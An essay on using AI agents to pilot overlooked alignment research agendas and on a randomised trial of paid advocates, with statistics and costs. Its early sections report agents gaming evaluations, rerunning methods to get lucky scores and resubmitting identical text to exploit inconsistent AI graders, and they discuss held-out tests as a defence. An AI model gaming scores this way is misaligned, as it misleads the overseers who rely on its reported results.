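*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that carries out hundreds of AI-generated ideas, and an attempt to train a model to propose better ones. Training improved the model's average idea but not its best, because the model converged on a few ideas that were easy to carry out. This would be a serious fault in a search for neglected agendas, where the best idea matters most.

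A funder can get agents to explore different ideas by giving each a different starting point. Wen and colleagues found that agents given distinct directions made faster progress and kept exploring more kinds of method. However, Chen, Wen and Kirchner found no gain in performance when they gave five agents different ideas that came from human researchers. Even if variety does not raise scores, a funder who wants to know whether an overlooked idea works has to make sure some agent tries it.

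False passes also become more common when attempts are easy to repeat. Chen, Wen and Kirchner caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had run the same method again, hoping to get a better score by luck. If a bad agenda has a 10% chance of passing by luck, and an agent runs the pilot five times and reports the best result, that chance rises to 41%. A good agenda's chance also rises, from 50% to 97%, but only about 1 in 43 passing agendas would then be good.

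The simplest defence is to hold back some questions for a single final test. In *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, Skye and Eam (2026) gave an agent 12 hours to make a model safer. The agent could measure its progress on 338 questions as often as it liked, but the researchers used another 337 only after it had committed to a version.

### Why agents could create a new bias

All of these agents were trying to raise a score. In *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, the research group Arcadia Impact reports giving agents a vaguer goal. It asked them to gather evidence for a blog post about whether AI systems were shaping AI safety researchers' opinions, and had another AI system mark the result. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. The agents had worked out that the marking was inconsistent and were resubmitting the same text to get a lucky score. Much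 the same thing happened when Arcadia repeated the exercise with a different model.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference by distinguishing crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. Experts can reliably agree on whether somebody has completed a crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing code for an experiment. Fuzzy tasks have no clear criteria, and human judgment on some of them is also consistently wrong. Training an AI system to satisfy human judges on those tasks teaches it to make the mistakes that judges miss.

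In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) expects experiments to become automated before conceptual research for a similar reason, since conceptual research offers no verifiable sign of progress. Companies also want agents that can run experiments to improve their products, so they will develop those skills whether or not alignment funders pay for them. This division does not exactly match the usual one between theory and experiment, because an agent can prove a theorem and a computer can check the proof, but somebody still has to decide whether the theorem matters for real AI systems.

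Cheap experiments could therefore tilt the field further towards agendas that have a metric to improve. Suppose a funder splits $1.5 million equally between experimental and conceptual pilots. An eight-hour pilot by an agent costs about $176 at the hourly rate of $22, including computing, that Wen and colleagues report. A 100-hour pilot by a person paid $150 an hour costs $15,000. With enough candidates, the funder could run about 4,260 experimental pilots and 50 conceptual ones. If 1 agenda in 100 is good in both groups and pilots pass half of the good ones, the funder would find 21 good experimental agendas on average, and probably no good conceptual ones. It might then conclude that conceptual work rarely succeeds, even though good agendas were equally common in both groups.

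To avoid this mistake, a funder should compare pass rates within each group rather than the number of successes. It should also be willing to pay more for a conceptual pilot, both because agents do conceptual work badly and because experiments are now cheap. Cotton-Barratt argues that automated experiments make deciding what to measure more valuable, and Wen and colleagues expect designing good tests to become the main bottleneck.

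Agents are also unsuited to running the whole search. Bowkis and colleagues list allocating resources between research directions among the important fuzzy tasks that people find hard to supervise. Agents built on the same model may also share blind spots, so a hundred of them agreeing that an agenda is worthless could be little better evidence than one of them saying so.

### Measuring what an advocate does

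A search of this kind could find good agendas without showing how much advocates matter. To measure that directly, a funder could assign paid advocates to agendas at random. Nobody appears to have done this, but in the study of economists seeking jobs, researchers randomly chose which candidates to promote, and Boudreau concludes that randomised experiments inside working review systems are feasible.

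The funder would first collect agendas that had passed a basic check and had no active supporters. It would publish a clear summary of each, so that the trial measured the effect of advocacy and not just the effect of making an idea easy to find. It would also give half of the agendas, chosen at random, an advocate who would spend a fixed number of hours giving talks, answering objections and approaching possible recruits.

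After perhaps 18 months, someone who did not know which agendas had advocates would count the agendas that an independent team had taken up. The rules would have to define in advance what counts as independent work on an agenda, for example at least three months of work by people not paid by the advocate or the trial.

Suppose that teams take up 10% of agendas without an advocate (*p₁*) and 40% of those with one (*p₂*). The number of agendas needed in each group is approximately

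*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] / (*p₂* − *p₁*)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real (its power). The result is 7.84 × 0.33 / 0.09, or about 29 agendas in each group. A stricter formula for small samples gives 38.

A smaller effect would be much harder to detect:

| Uptake without an advocate | Uptake with an advocate | Agendas needed in each group |
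|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 29 |
| 10% | 30% | 59 |
| 10% | 20% | 197 |

Most measured effects of promotion in science are modest, although gaining a first advocate may matter more than extra praise for a published paper. If advocates only doubled uptake from 10% to 20%, a trial with 29 agendas in each group would miss the effect about four times in five. A larger trial may be impossible in alignment alone, since the latest annual review lists only about 70 agendas. To enlarge the trial, the funder could include single projects as well as whole agendas, or run it in several fields.

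The trial would be cheap for the largest funders. If time cost $150 an hour, 29 advocates working 200 hours each would cost $870,000, and summaries of all 58 agendas, at 20 hours each, would add $174,000. The total of just over $1 million is about a thousandth of what Coefficient Giving expects to give in 2026.

Advocates might attract people to poor agendas as easily as to good ones, so higher uptake would not show that they had improved the field. The funder should therefore run a blind pilot of every agenda in both groups and see whether teams took up the ones that passed. With so few agendas, this would reveal only a strong pattern.

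The main ethical problem is that the trial uses persuasion to influence how people spend years of their careers. Advocates should say that they are paid and that their agenda was chosen at random, even though this may make them less persuasive. They should be free to withdraw if they come to think their agenda is harmful or hopeless, but the analysis should still count that agenda as having had an advocate. Agendas in the control group could get advocates after the trial ends.

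The people involved also need to agree on credit. In the study by Si, Hashimoto and Yang, the people who contributed ideas agreed in advance that whoever carried them out would own the projects, and anyone who published had to disclose whether the idea came from a person or an AI system. The person who first proposed an old agenda might reasonably want more recognition than these terms provide.

Spillover between the groups could distort the result. Suppose that without any advocates, teams would take up 3 of the 29 agendas in each group. Advocates raise this to 9 in the group that has them, but two of the extra teams would otherwise have worked on agendas in the other group, where the number falls to 1. The measured gap would then be 28 percentage points, even though advocates raised uptake of their own agendas by only 21 points, partly at the expense of others. Spillover can also shrink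 the gap, for instance if a talk about one agenda makes people curious about a similar one that has no advocate.

The funder could reduce both problems by putting closely related agendas in the same group, although this would require a larger sample. The funder should also ask every team that takes up an agenda what it would have worked on otherwise.
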